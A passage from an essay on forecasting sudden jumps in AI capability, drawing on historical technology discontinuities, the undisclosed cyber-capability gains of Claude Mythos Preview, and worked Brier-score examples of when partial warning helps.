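Sempere tried to avoid that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that its editors had compiled for other reasons. Sempere judged that 12 of them had a big jump and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. The sample is less biased, but the measurement is more subjective because Sempere mostly judged each technology by reading its Wikipedia entry.

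Either rate is hard to apply to AI. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. By that standard o1 wouldn't count, because its rise on the Epoch index equaled only about two years of such progress. AI changes so fast that a jump equal to only months of progress can be important.

The survey's individual cases may be more useful than its averages. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, followed the same pattern. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and a ballistic missile that can cross an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles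 an hour. Grace thinks someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted that jump.

Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors came with much less warning. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and their understanding of superconductivity seemed to rule it out above about 30 kelvin until they found a ceramic that superconducts above 90. Other jumps came from a decision to build something very large, such as the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never found enough traffic.

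Only two of the ten cases, the plane and the missile, clearly fit the threshold pattern. The count rises to four if we include the two Atlantic telegraph cables, on the grounds that telegraphs already worked on land. Either way, forecasters relying on thresholds would have missed most of these jumps, though ten cases leave a wide margin of error and none comes from AI.

### What developers don't disclose

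Outsiders see a developer's internal base models and new methods late, if at all, and rarely see its failed runs. OpenAI's loss series, for example, came out years after the first models in it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, shows how far capabilities can advance out of public view. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (exploit development). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

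Outsiders took some time to establish even that. Some early comparisons used an older internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, so they couldn't show much difference between the two models. The gap became clear only after harder tests came out, and Epoch AI published its analysis in June.

It is still unclear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the rise may reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s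 cyber capabilities* is more positive about the model overall, calling it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say for certain what caused the jump. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reports that its own version of the capability index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it places the break in the trend. It credits the gains it can identify to human research but withholds the details as too sensitive to publish. Outsiders can't reproduce the measured speedup because the index relies on internal benchmarks, and few of those are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

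*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the release, suggests that larger training compute was probably another factor. Which trend the model broke is also disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found it broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all developers, because Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis means much.

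This secrecy complicates any count of past cases. Mythos Preview may have used a method that was on every forecaster's list, or one that nobody outside its developer had heard of. Adding it to the invented sample of five would make the share of jumps that followed a visible threshold either 4/6 (67%) or 5/6 (83%), before allowing for chance. The Good–Turing estimate is also uncertain, because nobody can say whether the case belongs to a kind seen before.

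Developers could fix part of this without revealing their methods. They could deposit dated forecasts and a record of failed runs with an outside reviewer, then release both after a delay. Anthropic gave some external reviewers more detail about the Mythos research than it gave the public.

### When partial warning is worth having

Despite these limits, some warning is better than none under certain conditions, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a benchmark has, on average, a 10% chance of a jump each year. Half of the jumps come from unlisted methods and are equally likely in any year. The other half come from listed methods and occur only in the one year in five when such a method is close to its threshold. The chance of a jump is then about 30% in those years and 5% in the rest.

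A forecaster who tracks the listed methods can give those two figures, while one who relies on the base rate forecasts 10% every year. The tracker's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.080, compared with 0.090 for the base rate (lower is better). That is an 11% improvement, even though the tracker knows nothing about half of all jumps.

Overconfidence can easily eliminate that gain. If the tracker's forecast is 70% instead of 30% when a method is near its threshold, the score rises to 0.112, which is worse than forecasting the base rate. The break-even forecast is about 52%. With so few past cases, nobody can tell whether the right figure is 30% or 70%, so a tracker should stay fairly close to the base rate. Its forecast also shouldn't drop to zero when no listed method is close, because unlisted methods still contribute 5% a year.

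A better score doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose that preparing for a jump costs 20% of the damage it would prevent. At a constant 10% risk, preparation is never worthwhile, and the expected loss is 10% of the damage each year. Someone with the tracker's figures would prepare only in the 30% years, which lowers the expected yearly total, including the cost of preparation, to 8%. The tracker's figures wouldn't change the decision if preparation cost 3% of the damage, when it would be worth doing every year, or 40%, when it would never be worth doing.
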